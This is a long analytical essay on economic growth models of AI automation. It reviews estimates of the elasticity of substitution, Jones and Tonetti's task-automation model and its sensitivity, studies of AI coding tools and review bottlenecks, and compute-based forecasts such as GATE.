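Four studies used different methods to estimate the elasticity of substitution, and all put it below 1. Knoblach and co-authors (2020), in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, pooled decades of published estimates and found a long-run range of 0.45 to 0.87. Gechert and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, also pooled earlier studies, but correcting for publication bias and weak methods lowered their average from about 0.9 to 0.3. Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, built up from data on individual factories and found 0.5 to 0.7. Young (2025), in *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity*, fitted a production function with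 capital, labour and intermediate goods to US industry data and found 0.4 to 0.5.

σ across tasks should be lower still, because these estimates also include the effect of firms shifting tasks from people to machines when wages rise. Jones and Tonetti show that if no tasks shifted from people to machines, the capital–labour elasticity would equal σ.

The difference can be large. In one of their simulations, machines multiply and take over more and more tasks, while the share of income going to machine owners stays at about 36%. One would expect a steady share if the capital–labour elasticity were 1, but σ in that simulation is 0.3. So if firms had time to automate tasks during the years Young studied, his estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 could be consistent with a σ far below 0.3. If they didn't, σ could be close to 0.5.

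In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti's slides used σ = 0.5 and cited Young, while noting that σ should be lower than capital–labour estimates. By late March they had lowered it to 0.3, treating the published estimates as upper bounds and citing Gechert and colleagues' average. The lower value is more consistent with their note, but the estimates don't single out 0.3. An upper bound of 0.3 would also allow 0.1, and Oberfield and Raval's higher figures would allow 0.5. The evidence that σ is below 1 is good, but the choice between 0.3 and 0.5 is mostly judgement, and it has a large effect on the result. Automating all cognitive work would raise GDP by about a fifth if σ is 0.3 and by half if it is 0.5.

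Past estimates may also be a poor guide to AI. They come from periods when wages and machine prices changed gradually, whereas AI could make some work thousands of times cheaper. The CES formula assumes that σ stays the same across that range, which nobody has tested. Firms can also redesign what they make. If shaping became expensive enough, the bakery could sell tin loaves, which need hardly any shaping. In the long run, this would act like a higher σ. But the last tasks left to automate may be the ones firms find hardest to do without, so σ among them could be lower than the average.

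### Accounting for seventy years of automation

Jones and Tonetti work out how much automation contributed to past growth using official data on US private business from 1950 to 2023, agriculture from 1950 to 2021, and four other industries from 1987 to 2017. The data cover output, capital, labour and the split of income between capital and labour. They use these to calculate labour-augmenting productivity, which grew by 2.3% a year in private business.

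Automation accounts for at least $x/(1-\sigma)$ of that growth, where $x$ is the automation rate. What remains is an upper bound on $g_0$, the base rate of productivity growth without the boost from faster-improving machines:

$$g_0 \le g_A - \frac{x}{1-\sigma}$$

Here $g_A$ is the growth of labour-augmenting productivity. With $x$ at 1.7% and σ at 0.3, the automation part is 2.4%, so $g_0$ is at most −0.1% a year. Yet total factor productivity grew by 1.2% a year. Machines received 35% of income on average, so to account for that growth they must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

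To derive the inequality, Jones and Tonetti assume that newly automated tasks had used, on average, at least as much labour as the tasks people kept. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that work that is hard for people, such as complex mathematics, tends to be easy for machines, and vice versa. People are slow at tasks that are hard for them, so those tasks use a lot of labour. The argument is plausible for calculation, and Jones and Tonetti say that future work could test it with data. If firms had automated mostly small, easy tasks, automation would have freed fewer workers, and the bound on $g_0$ would not hold.

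### Asking ChatGPT which tasks machines do

Official statistics don't record what fraction of tasks machines perform, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to search the historical literature. For each industry, the tool listed 100 to 150 essential tasks, such as attaching tyres or installing windscreens in a car plant, and estimated how far firms had automated each task at ten-year intervals. Each industry's automated share is the simple average across its tasks.

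The yearly figures in this table follow from the shares that Jones and Tonetti report for private business:

| Period | Automated share | Share of all tasks automated each year | Share of remaining human tasks automated each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1975 | 33% to 55% | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| 1975–2000 | 55% to 72% | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| 2000–2023 | 72% to 81% | 0.4% | 1.7% |

Machines have taken over fewer tasks each year, but a nearly constant proportion of those remaining. That matches the equal-proportion schedule, under which growth doesn't surge as the last tasks are automated. If the estimates are right, Erdil and Besiroglu's late surge requires AI to depart from the pattern of the past seventy years. AI might well do so, and some industries have already automated faster than average. The rate was 4.2% a year in computers and electronics and 3.2% in software, where it rose substantially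 over the period.

Jones and Tonetti call this measurement heroic, and the details support that description. They have not yet repeated the exercise enough times to estimate margins of error. In their printed instructions for the car industry, they ask ChatGPT to consider what fraction of farms had automated a task, apparently because the wording was left over from the instructions for agriculture.

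A more serious problem is that the car industry's list includes only tasks that existed in 1950 and still exist today, so it leaves out any work that people have taken up since. If much of that newer work is essential and still done by people, the human fraction has fallen more slowly than 1.7% a year.

### Freezing automation in 1950

The claim that automation drove most past growth rests on an estimate of how much slower growth would have been if US businesses had automated nothing after 1950. The lost growth equals the fall in machines' share of income multiplied by the gap between how fast machines and people improve. In private business, the loss is at least 1.0 of the 1.2 percentage points of yearly productivity growth (87% before rounding).

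The same exercise gives smaller losses for individual industries: at least 57% in motor vehicles, 50% in retail and in software, and 20% in computers. One reason is that Jones and Tonetti freeze these industries in 1987, which leaves less time for the loss to build up. The loss in agriculture, which they also freeze in 1950, is only 28%, partly because machines already earned a large share of farm income.

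They assume throughout that machines would have improved just as fast even if firms could never have given them new tasks. But firms would then have had less reason to develop better machines, so a real freeze could have caused an even larger loss.

Jones and Tonetti rerun the calculation with other inputs. For private business, they get:

| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, automation rate halved |
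|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on $g_0$ (% a year) | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.9 | 1.1 |
| Machines' lead over people, at least (points a year) | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| Growth lost by freezing automation, at least | 57% | 87% | 134% | not given |

A loss of 134%, the main result in January, when σ was 0.5, means that productivity would have fallen. Easier substitution makes automation look more important because, with a higher σ, concentrating workers on fewer tasks explains more of the growth in labour-augmenting productivity. That leaves less for general progress, so the method must attribute the rest to faster machines.

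The last column matters most. Jones and Tonetti leave its final entry blank, but their formula limits how large it could be. Even if machines' share of income had fallen to zero, a lead of 0.1 points on an average share of 35% would amount to only about 3% of growth. This figure is a lower bound, so automation may have contributed more, but the method could no longer show that it contributed much.

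If the automation rate were halved, starting from the same 1950 figure, people would still have done about 36% of tasks in 2023 instead of 19%. A language model could easily make an error of that size when averaging over a whole economy, especially if it omits new human work. The result therefore depends far more on the automation rate than on σ.

The reported size of automation's contribution to growth has varied too. In February, Balsinde reported Jones and Tonetti's estimate as around half, but the freeze exercise now gives at least 87%. Jones and Tonetti's historical work is good evidence that growth needed machines to keep spreading to new tasks, but not good evidence for any particular percentage.

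### Computers' share of income

Data on computers provide a check on the elasticity of substitution (σ) that doesn't rely on ChatGPT. Computers' share of US business income fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, which is consistent with a σ below 1.

The size of the fall gives less support to a σ of 0.3. Productivity in making computers grew almost 12 points a year faster than in private business overall. If the relative cost of computing fell at that pace for 23 years, it ended at about 7% of its starting level. If computers had kept doing exactly the same tasks, their share of income would have fallen to about 0.7% with a σ of 0.3, or 1.2% with a σ of 0.5. A fall to only 3.0% would require a σ of nearly 0.9.

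But firms also gave computers much more to do, so a low σ with rapid automation can produce the same 3.0% as a high σ with little automation. Separating these two explanations would require a measure of how many new tasks computers took on.

### How Britain escaped its dependence on land

The Industrial Revolution is the best-documented case of an economy overcoming a bottleneck, in this case land. Until then, land had provided food for people and working animals, as well as much of the fuel. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) fitted a growth model to centuries of British data and found that, until 1600, wages rose only when the population fell. Productivity then began to grow. After about 1800, wages rose more in 60 years than they had in the previous 200.

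Land rents in Britain stayed nearly flat after 1750, even though population, wages and the capital stock all grew quickly, which should have made land scarcer and rents much higher. The obvious explanation is steam power, because coal needed very little land to supply energy that had previously come from woods and pasture. Fernihough and O'Rourke (2020) found that being near a coalfield explains much of the growth of European cities, but only after 1750.

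Some people expect AI to substitute for labour as coal substituted for land. The comparison illustrates the distinction between substitution within a task and substitution between tasks. Coal replaced land as a source of energy, but growing wheat still required land. The example of coal shows that growth can speed up a great deal when a substitute takes over many uses of a scarce input, even if the input is still needed for others.

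Coal's replacement of land is weaker evidence for explosive growth. British output grew by at most a few percent a year during the Industrial Revolution, about a tenth of the 30% threshold. Labour also has a far wider range of uses than land did, so a single invention is less likely to replace it in most of them. If AI were replacing labour as coal replaced land, labour's share of income should fall. In Jones and Tonetti's data, that share fell from 67% in 2000 to 58% in 2023, but generative AI had barely reached most firms by then, so a further fall wouldn't by itself show that AI was responsible.

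### From writing code to shipping software

Software gives the earliest view of what happens when AI speeds up one stage of production much more than the others. Developers save their changes in bundles called commits, then combine these into a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues usually review before it joins the main program. A release is a finished version that users can install.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Developers who used every type of tool made 180% more commits, but worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. The 30% comes from autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types, and from agents that work under a developer's supervision.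 The study does not estimate what fully autonomous agents add to releases.

The effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption show where the gains disappear:

| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

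As the tools have improved, the bottleneck has moved towards the end of the process. With autocomplete, nearly all of the loss came before the pull request. Supervised agents raised pull requests by 65% but releases by only 20%, which means that much of the loss now comes after the pull request.

Demirer and colleagues also estimate how hard it is to replace human effort at each stage with more output from the stage before. An elasticity of substitution of 0.25 best reproduces the pattern for autocomplete. This is close to Jones and Tonetti's 0.3 but does little to confirm it, because the estimate covers one industry over about seven months and holds human effort at the later stages fixed. Demirer and colleagues call the exercise suggestive.

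Their own results for agents show how quickly such a limit can move. With an elasticity of 0.25 and their estimate that code accounts for three quarters of the next stage, unlimited code would raise the number of files changed by at most 59%. Supervised agents raised it by 187%, because they also took over work at the later stage, such as editing several files at once. A low elasticity that is accurate for today's tools can therefore be a poor guide to the effects of the next generation.

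### Slow adjustment or a lasting bottleneck

Code review is the clearest test because people do it and faster coding creates more of it. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 data from Faros AI, a company that sells software for measuring engineering work. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but the number of bugs rose by 9% and reviews took 91% longer, apparently because faster coding was creating a queue for human reviewers.

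*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a software company as its engineers adopted AI. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company met it in the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then kept rising as they used it more. The number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled, and within months automated tools were reviewing more of them than people were. A growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment.

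This looks more like adjustment than a lasting limit. The company automated part of the review and did the rest less thoroughly, rather than wait for more reviewers. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, nor did the number of follow-up fixes. Either some of the earlier review had been unnecessary, or the damage from lighter review takes longer to appear. The company was an unusually favourable case, with no limits on its engineers' use of AI tools, and He and colleagues treat its gains as closer to an upper bound than an average. Even there, productivity barely improved in older parts of the code.

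The two studies explain the growth in gains over time differently. He et al. link it to each developer's accumulated use. Demirer et al. found that people who adopted the coding agent Claude Code soon after its launch saw little improvement until a much better model arrived, when their gains rose sharply. If experience matters most, existing tools should keep delivering larger gains as workers learn and firms reorganise. Further gains depend on continued AI progress if better models matter most. Both explanations are compatible with a temporary bottleneck, but they imply that it would last for different lengths of time.

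Neither study shows that the whole economy gets much more useful software. A merged pull request is only an intermediate product, and releases may lag behind code by more than the thirty weeks that Demirer and colleagues measured. They also found that new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before coding agents spread to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%.

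Many of these apps may be poor, in which case better AI testing and design could help. But users also have limited time and may not find good new apps among so many. More capable coding tools would do little about that, because customers' attention is the scarce input.

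## Models in which automation speeds up invention

The examples so far have taken the pace of automation as given. But automation could speed itself up. It raises output, part of the extra output pays for research, and research improves machines, which then take over more tasks. Whether this loop makes growth explode depends on how much of the gain from one round carries over into the next, and how soon growth explodes depends mainly on the automation rate.

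### The loop in Jones and Tonetti's model

If the bakery spends a fixed share of its sales on designing better machines, its design budget doubles when sales double. But the designers find the easy improvements first, so each improvement costs more than the last.

Jones and Tonetti describe this trade-off for the whole economy with one equation:

$$\dot Q = \bar q\,R^{\lambda}Q^{\phi}$$

Here $Q$ is the stock of ideas, $\dot Q$ is the number of new ideas a year, $R$ is research spending and $\bar q$ is a constant. (The letters λ and φ had other meanings in earlier examples.) With λ at 1, doubling research spending doubles the number of new ideas a year. With φ at −2, doubling the stock of ideas cuts that number to a quarter, because good ideas get harder to find. Research spending therefore has to grow by 3% a year to keep the stock growing by 1% a year. A guest on the podcast Epoch After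 Hours called the standard equation of this kind very simple, but reasonable for many purposes.

New ideas improve machines much more than people. In the slower of Jones and Tonetti's two simulations, 1% more ideas makes machines 4.13% more productive and people 0.5% more productive. Research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so automating a task in production also automates it in research.

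### What Φ measures

A single number, Φ, gives the strength of the loop:

$$\Phi = \frac{\lambda}{1-\phi}\left(\theta_\ell + \frac{s_K^*}{1-s_K^*}\,\theta_k\right)$$

The first factor, λ/(1 − φ), is the percentage by which the stock of ideas eventually rises when research spending rises by 1%. It is one third with Jones and Tonetti's values.

The bracket is the percentage by which output per person eventually rises when the stock of ideas rises by 1%. It adds a gain from better workers to a gain from better machines, and $\theta_\ell$ and $\theta_k$ are the 0.5 and 4.13 above. In the long run, machine owners receive a share $s_K^*$ of income, about 36%. Better machines directly raise output in proportion to that share, and the economy then invests part of the extra output in more machines. Together these effects multiply $\theta_k$ by 0.57.

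So in the slower simulation, 1% more output leads to 0.33% more ideas, and those ideas lead to 0.95% more output per person. That is one trip round the loop, and Φ is 0.95. The next trip adds 0.90%, the one after that 0.86%, and all the trips together add 19%. Population growth of 1% a year keeps starting the loop afresh, so output per person eventually grows by 19% a year. With $n$ as population growth, the formula is

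$$g_y = \frac{\Phi n}{1-\Phi}$$

If the population grew by only 0.5% a year, long-run growth would be 9.5%. With a constant population, growth would gradually fall to zero. If Φ is above 1, each round of feedback adds more than the one before, and growth explodes even with a constant population.

This condition determines the outcome only in the borderline case, where the fraction of tasks done by humans shrinks but never reaches zero. If all tasks are automated, growth explodes even when Φ is 0.95. If humans keep doing a fixed fraction of tasks, growth eventually slows to 0.5% a year even when Φ is 2.

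### Two simulations of the next decades

The slower simulation continues the pattern of US private business, and the faster one extends that of the computer industry to the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti give these results in their draft of 29 March 2026, version 0.4, which they mark as preliminary:

| | AI continues the past | AI breaks with the past |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
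| Automation rate at the start | 1.7% a year | 4% a year |
| Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | above 6% in 2030, near 10% in 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above trend in 2060 | infinite around 2060, unless some tasks stay human |

If income is 13% above trend after forty years, growth has averaged only 0.3 percentage points a year above trend. In the faster version, the growth rates imply that income reaches about 2.4 times its trend level by 2040.

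The fast version assumes that the whole economy began to improve like the computer industry around 2020, so its calendar dates matter less than the forty years it takes to reach infinite income. If that change began in 2030 instead, the same path would lead to infinite income around 2070.

The results differ between versions. In the January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti set σ to 0.5 and projected income 19% above trend in 2060. Φ was above 1 even though they had calibrated the model to ordinary history. In slides from May, Jones renamed the fast version "Moore's Law Everywhere", and growth in it reached 13%. If σ was 0.2 by then, as Bayesian Investor reports, some other input must have changed too, because a lower σ alone should slow growth. The figures in their National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, dated 23 November 2026, may differ again.

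### A threshold that small changes can cross

In the slower version, Φ is so close to 1 that modest changes decide whether growth eventually explodes. The table changes one input at a time in Jones and Tonetti's formula and leaves the others alone:

| Change | Φ | Long-run growth per person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 19% |
| New ideas respond less to spending (λ = 0.9) | 0.86 | 6% |
| New ideas respond more to spending (λ = 1.1) | 1.05 | explosive |
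| Ideas get harder to find more quickly (φ = −2.5) | 0.82 | 4.5% |
| Ideas get harder to find more slowly (φ = −1.5) | 1.14 | explosive |
| Machine owners receive 33% of income | 0.84 | 5.4% |
| Machine owners receive 40% of income | 1.08 | explosive |
| Ideas help people twice as much ($\theta_\ell$ = 1) | 1.12 | explosive |

Nobody knows these inputs to within a tenth, and an apparent error in the March draft shows how much a small difference can matter. Jones and Tonetti list 3.46 for the parameter µ, which governs how steeply machines' ability falls off towards the hardest tasks, and 3.93 for a companion parameter. They probably swapped the two values in the table, because their own formula produces the results they report, a 36% share of income for machine owners and a Φ of 0.95, when µ is 3.93. A µ of 3.46 would raise the share to 41% and Φ to 1.13, and the model would then predict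 an explosion instead of steady growth.

They also give a rougher formula that links Φ to things economists can estimate:

$$\Phi \approx \frac{\hat\psi_\ell + \frac{x}{1-\sigma}}{g_Y}$$

The numerator is the rate at which people improve (0.5% a year) plus the contribution of automation. The denominator is the growth rate of total output (3% a year). Φ is about 1 when the automation rate $x$ is 1.7% and σ is 0.3. It rises to 1.3 at σ = 0.5, which is consistent with the explosive result of the January draft, and falls to 0.8 at σ = 0.1.

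If the automation rate is half what ChatGPT estimated, Φ falls to about 0.57 and long-run growth falls to 1.3% a year, below current US growth. If AI instead doubles the automation rate, Φ rises to about 1.8. No value of σ between 0.1 and 0.5 changes Φ as much.

### Why even an explosion takes decades

With Φ at 2, each trip round the loop doubles the gain, yet the explosion still takes forty years. Jones and Tonetti attribute the delay to weak links. The research equation helps to show how slowly the loop gathers speed. If $g_Q$ is the growth rate of ideas and $g_Y$ the growth rate of total output, the equation implies

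$$\frac{\dot g_Q}{g_Q} = g_Y - 3g_Q$$

Idea growth speeds up only if output grows more than three times as fast as the stock of ideas. At the start, output grows by 3% and ideas by 1%, so idea growth is steady.

In the slower version, idea growth of 1% can eventually support output growth of 3.9%, including 1% from population. That is 0.9 points more than the required 3%, so idea growth would rise from 1% to 1.009% after a year. In the faster version, the same idea growth supports output growth of 7.2%, and idea growth would rise to 1.042%. These increases are small because weak links limit how much output each new idea supports.

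If output responded to new ideas at once, the faster version would explode after about 27 years. The simulation takes longer partly because firms have to build the machines out of each year's investment. Under the same assumption of an instant response, the explosion would come after about 125 years when Φ is 1.13. Crossing the threshold therefore makes very little difference over the next few decades, even though it completely changes the distant future.

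Part of the early acceleration may come from an assumption about productivity rather than from the loop. To match past growth, Jones and Tonetti need a drag of 0.6% a year on productivity from sources other than better machines and better workers. In their simulations, this drag slowly fades to zero, which would eventually add at least 0.6 percentage points to growth. In the slower version, growth rises by only 0.5 points in total, from 2% to 2.5% by 2075. If the drag reflects something lasting, such as growing misallocation of resources, even that mild acceleration could shrink.

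### Why early data cannot separate a delay from a block

In the slower version, making 3% of tasks permanently impossible to automate has no visible effect on growth for 75 years, because it barely changes machines' ability at the tasks firms are automating now. The model represents that ability with a fixed number for each task, which falls steeply towards the hardest tasks. Jones and Tonetti impose the limit by subtracting the same tiny amount from every task's number, which reduces it to zero only for the hardest 3%.

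The next table, calculated from their formula, shows how much of machines' ability the subtraction removes at the next task in line. The last two columns show how long automation takes to get there from the 19% of tasks that people still had in 2023, if the automation rate stays constant:

| Tasks left to people | Loss of machine ability at the next task | Years at 1.7% a year | Years at 4% a year |
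|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | 0.07% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.9% | 38 | 16 |
| 5% | 13% | 79 | 33 |
| 3% | 100% | 109 | 46 |

Until people do only about 5% of tasks, an economy with a permanent limit on automation automates almost exactly as fast as one without. Better GDP statistics would not help distinguish the two before then, because the economies themselves are almost identical.

A few years of growth data could still distinguish the slow version from the fast one, since 4% growth looks quite different from 2%. But a fast start wouldn't show that every task will eventually be automated. Evidence about that has to come from the hardest tasks, for example from whether robots can look after confused patients at any cost. The model's smooth curve is also an assumption, and if the last tasks differ in kind from the earlier ones, progress on the earlier ones reveals even less about whether the last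 can be automated.

### Explosive growth before full automation

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 1, growth can explode while people still do a large part of the work. Each task's share of costs then stays the same however cheap the task becomes, so improving the machines never becomes less important to total output.

Suppose that 3% more research spending eventually makes the whole economy 1% more productive, and that machines do a share β of all tasks. Higher productivity pays for more machines, which raise output further, until 1% more productivity has produced 1/(1 − β)% more output. A full trip round the loop multiplies the gain by

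$$\frac{1}{3(1-\beta)}$$

Each trip around the loop produces a larger gain than the last once machines do more than two thirds of the tasks. At 80% automation, each gain is 1.67 times the previous one, while at 50% it is only two thirds as large, so growth stays finite. The threshold depends on how hard ideas are to find. If 2% more research were enough to raise productivity by 1%, the threshold would be half of the tasks.

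Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek (2026) derive an automation threshold for the case of σ = 1, and one of their simulations reaches a singularity after six years. Jones and Tonetti count earlier work by the four among the papers showing how automating both goods and ideas could make growth explode. One objection is that σ is probably well below 1, in which case the Baumol effect weakens the loop and no fixed automated share short of 100% guarantees an explosion.

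Davidson and his co-authors reply that their result holds despite bottlenecks if automation is fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's own equations support this. In their model, newly automated tasks keep restoring machines' share of income, so the loop keeps its strength even at σ = 0.3, which is why growth explodes in the fast version. The disagreement between the two papers is therefore less about whether bottlenecks can stop an explosion than about how fast machines will take over the remaining tasks.

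But cutting the human fraction from 19% to 3% in six years would require an automation rate of about 31% a year, more than seven times the computer industry's. A single general-purpose system might reach that rate in office work, but automating physical work that fast would also require factories to build the robots.

### Bottlenecks inside research

Bottlenecks within research can also stall the feedback loop between automation and invention. Benjamin Jones argued in a 2025 paper that they may limit AI's effect on growth even when AI automates research and development. According to Jones and Tonetti, Benjamin Jones uses cost shares to analyze the production of ideas, as they do to analyze GDP.

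The table applies the formula for unlimited productivity to cases where AI does some part of research infinitely well and the rest stays as it is. It gives the rise in effective research and, allowing for ideas getting harder to find, the eventual rise in the stock of ideas. These illustrative calculations use Jones and Tonetti's research equation and leave out any feedback from higher output.

| Share of research costs automated | Effective research, σ = 0.3 | Effective research, σ = 0.5 | Stock of ideas, σ = 0.3 | Stock of ideas, σ = 0.5 |
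|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | +13% | +33% | +4% | +10% |
| 50% | +35% | 2-fold | +10% | +26% |
| 80% | 2-fold | 5-fold | +26% | +71% |
| 95% | 3.6-fold | 20-fold | +53% | 2.7-fold |

Ideas grow by about 1% a year in the model, so unlimited AI in half of all research would bring forward roughly ten years of progress at σ = 0.3. Automating 95% of research at σ = 0.5 would bring forward about a century of progress, and idea growth would initially jump from 1% to 20% a year. Both are level effects, so once the automated share stops rising, idea growth falls back towards the rate that ordinary increases in research spending can support.

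Bottlenecks inside research therefore look strong when AI does half the work and much weaker when it does nearly all of it. The value of σ within research matters as much as the automated share, and it may differ from the value for the whole economy. For example, a mathematician with a thousand AI assistants may need nothing else, while a drug company still has to wait for clinical trials. Jones and Tonetti's model can't capture a difference between research and the wider economy, because research in it uses the same tasks in the same proportions as everything else.

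Coey instead objects that this part of the model has only one kind of idea, so it treats AI that improves AI the same as any other invention. He suggests tracking several kinds of ideas that affect output differently. In such a model, AI software could advance much faster than, say, building methods.

The best reply is that a separate stock of AI ideas would mainly change how quickly AI improves at tasks it can already do. When σ is low, that adds little to output, just as unlimited software would add only about 1 or 2% to GDP. A separate stock would matter much more if AI research also produced systems that could do new tasks, because that would raise the automation rate. A model of recursive self-improvement therefore has to specify how better AI expands the range of tasks it can take over, and economists have little data for estimating this.

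Coey also doubts that λ and φ will stay at their historical values. AI might help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would raise φ, and choose better experiments, which would raise λ. He concedes that the evidence so far is anecdotal. Because Φ is so close to 1, even a small improvement in either would eventually make growth explosive, but not soon. If φ rose from −2 to −1, the shortcut used above would still put the explosion about 77 years away in the slower version. For an explosion within a decade or two, AI has to speed up automation as well as raise the returns to research.

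### Will the past rate of automation continue?

Most criticism of Jones and Tonetti's dates is about whether we can learn much about AI from seventy years of data on tractors, machine tools and office computers. Coey notes that a growth economist would have recognised all the model's building blocks ten years ago. He thinks the past three to five years brought important new information that a calibration to forty or more years of history leaves out.

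Jones and Tonetti's answer is the version based on computers. They call their two versions extremes and expect reality to be a mix of both. But the computer-based version is extreme only by historical standards. Its machines improve by about 10% a year, whereas the price of a given level of AI ability has recently been falling tenfold in a year. The computer industry is a reasonable model for equipment that gets steadily cheaper, but a poor upper bound for software that might learn most office jobs within a short period.

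Coey also proposes adding digital workers, AI agents that firms can multiply through investment. He thinks these could ease the main limit on growth, the slow increase in human labour. In one sense the model already includes them, because machines and people are perfect substitutes within a task and a machine can be a program. But it has no stock of machines that expands much faster than factories and vehicles do. Cheap digital workers would shorten the delay after firms automate cognitive tasks, but they would not do physical work such as rewiring a house.

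Coey's remaining suggestion is that joint production, in which people and machines do a task together, may better describe how people use AI on at least some tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's model, computers don't make anyone better at the tasks that people still do. A computer can raise a nurse's wage by making other tasks cheaper, but it doesn't make her better at nursing. If Coey is right, the assumption that people improve by only 0.5% a year is too low, and Φ passes 1 once that figure reaches about 0.64%.

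A defender of the model could reply that much joint work is automation of smaller tasks. If software drafts a nurse's notes, it has taken over the drafting, and she spends more time with patients. Which description fits better depends on how finely economists divide the work. But the reply fails if AI makes her better at the part she keeps, for instance by warning her early that a patient is getting worse. The 0.5% therefore deserves better support than introspection. (Coey himself admits that suggesting extensions is vastly easier than building them.)

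Bayesian Investor goes further and rejects the idea that there is a long tail of tasks that are slow to automate. He argues that AI crossed a threshold about ten years ago, when researchers moved from systems built for one task to systems that apply what they learn on one task to others. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, which he thinks is too early to show the effect. As evidence, he cites a graph by the AI evaluation group METR showing AI systems completing increasingly long tasks, and he claims that the pattern extends to physical work.

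He is right that the data can't rule this out. But Jones's slow growth comes mainly from slow automation, not almost entirely from the elasticity of substitution, as he says. With an automation rate of 2% a year, the earlier formula for growth, $x/(1-\sigma)$, gives growth of 2.5% when σ is 0.2 and still only 4% when σ is 0.5. At σ = 0.2, an automation rate of 24% would be enough for the 30% growth he expects. His focus on robots therefore makes more sense than his explanation of Jones's slow growth.

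By the same formula, his forecast requires the human fraction to fall from 19% to about 1% if growth averages 30% a year from 2026 to 2040 and σ is 0.3. General-purpose robots by 2030 could make that possible if factories could build enough of them in the following decade. METR's graph only weakly supports this, because it measures computer work, and a program that can write code for hours without help may still be unable to do physical work such as pulling a cable through an old wall.

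Some economists accept that AI is progressing rapidly but still expect moderate growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) call themselves extremely bullish on AI and think an explosion in its capabilities has already begun. But they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4 to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. For the opposing view, they quote Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who has said AI could push growth to 10 to 15% a year. One of his researchers advises people to expect the economy to double in the 2030s, apparently in the space of a year. Moll and Imas point out that Anthropic's own economic model reaches double-digit growth only in its "extreme" scenario.

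Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of his essay on AI and growth, is also more cautious than the forecasts from AI companies. He thinks growth could pass 5% a year if AI eventually removes almost all weak links, and expects the next 25 to 30 years to fall somewhere between that kind of acceleration and business as usual. (Jones has been on leave from Stanford as a paid employee of Anthropic since 30 June 2026. The company approached him after he had finished the essay.)

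Moll and Imas's baseline is close to the 4.2% growth that starts Jones and Tonetti's fast version. Moll and Imas make no claim about 2080 or 2100, so they could be right about the next 15 years even if growth later explodes. Their forecast would conflict with the fast version only around 2040, when growth in that simulation approaches 10%.

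## Models in which computing power drives automation

The dates in Jones and Tonetti's simulations depend on how fast machines have taken over tasks since 1950. Some AI researchers think computing power is a better guide. AI systems trained with more computation can generally do more tasks. Investment can increase the supply of computation, or improve algorithms so that they need less of it, much faster than industry replaced its machinery. In models built on this idea, the delay before full automation depends on how much more computation the hardest task needs than the first valuable tasks, and on how quickly the supply grows.

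In 1976 Hans Moravec estimated that computer vision systems had 1.6 million times less processing power than the part of the brain that handles sight. At the pace of Moore's law, computers would close that gap in about 40 years. *GATE* (2025), a paper by a team at Epoch AI, calls the forecast remarkably accurate because computer vision had become impressive by 2016. One success chosen in hindsight is weak evidence for a theory of the whole economy, but it shows that comparing computers' processing power with the brain's can predict progress on a narrow task.

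### The distance to the hardest task

In 2023, Tom Davidson built a growth model in which the largest AI training run so far determines what share of tasks AI can do, and a large enough run lets AI do them all. The user chooses how much computation AI needs for 20% of tasks and how much for 100%. Researchers call the difference in computation between AI's first large economic effects and full automation the FLOP gap, after the floating-point operation, a basic step of computer arithmetic.

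Both the gap and the supply are usually measured in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. If a new algorithm halves the computation needed for a given result, effective compute doubles. In GATE, the model that links AI investment to growth, hardware initially improves by 27.5% a year and software by 70%. At those rates, a constant budget buys ten times as much effective compute after about three years.

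GATE's default FLOP gap is about six orders of magnitude, or a millionfold, and closing it on a constant budget would take 18 years. In the model, full automation could require 10^33 to 10^41 operations, which implies gaps of four to a little over eight orders of magnitude and delays of 12 to 25 years. These requirements are extremely uncertain because they come mostly from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 comparisons of AI training with the human brain and with evolution.

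If hardware and software kept improving at GATE's starting rates, closing the gap of ten orders of magnitude that Erdil and Besiroglu allow for would take 30 years without any rise in spending, which fits their slowest case of 30 to 40 years. But GATE also assumes that progress slows as it approaches physical limits, which leave room for about five more orders of magnitude in hardware and four or five in software. Closing a gap of ten orders would therefore require much higher spending, and it could take more than 40 years if investors lose interest halfway.

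### From investment to output and back

GATE simulates the world economy from 2025. Each year, an imaginary decision-maker called a "social planner", who weighs all present and future consumption, divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, hardware research and software research.

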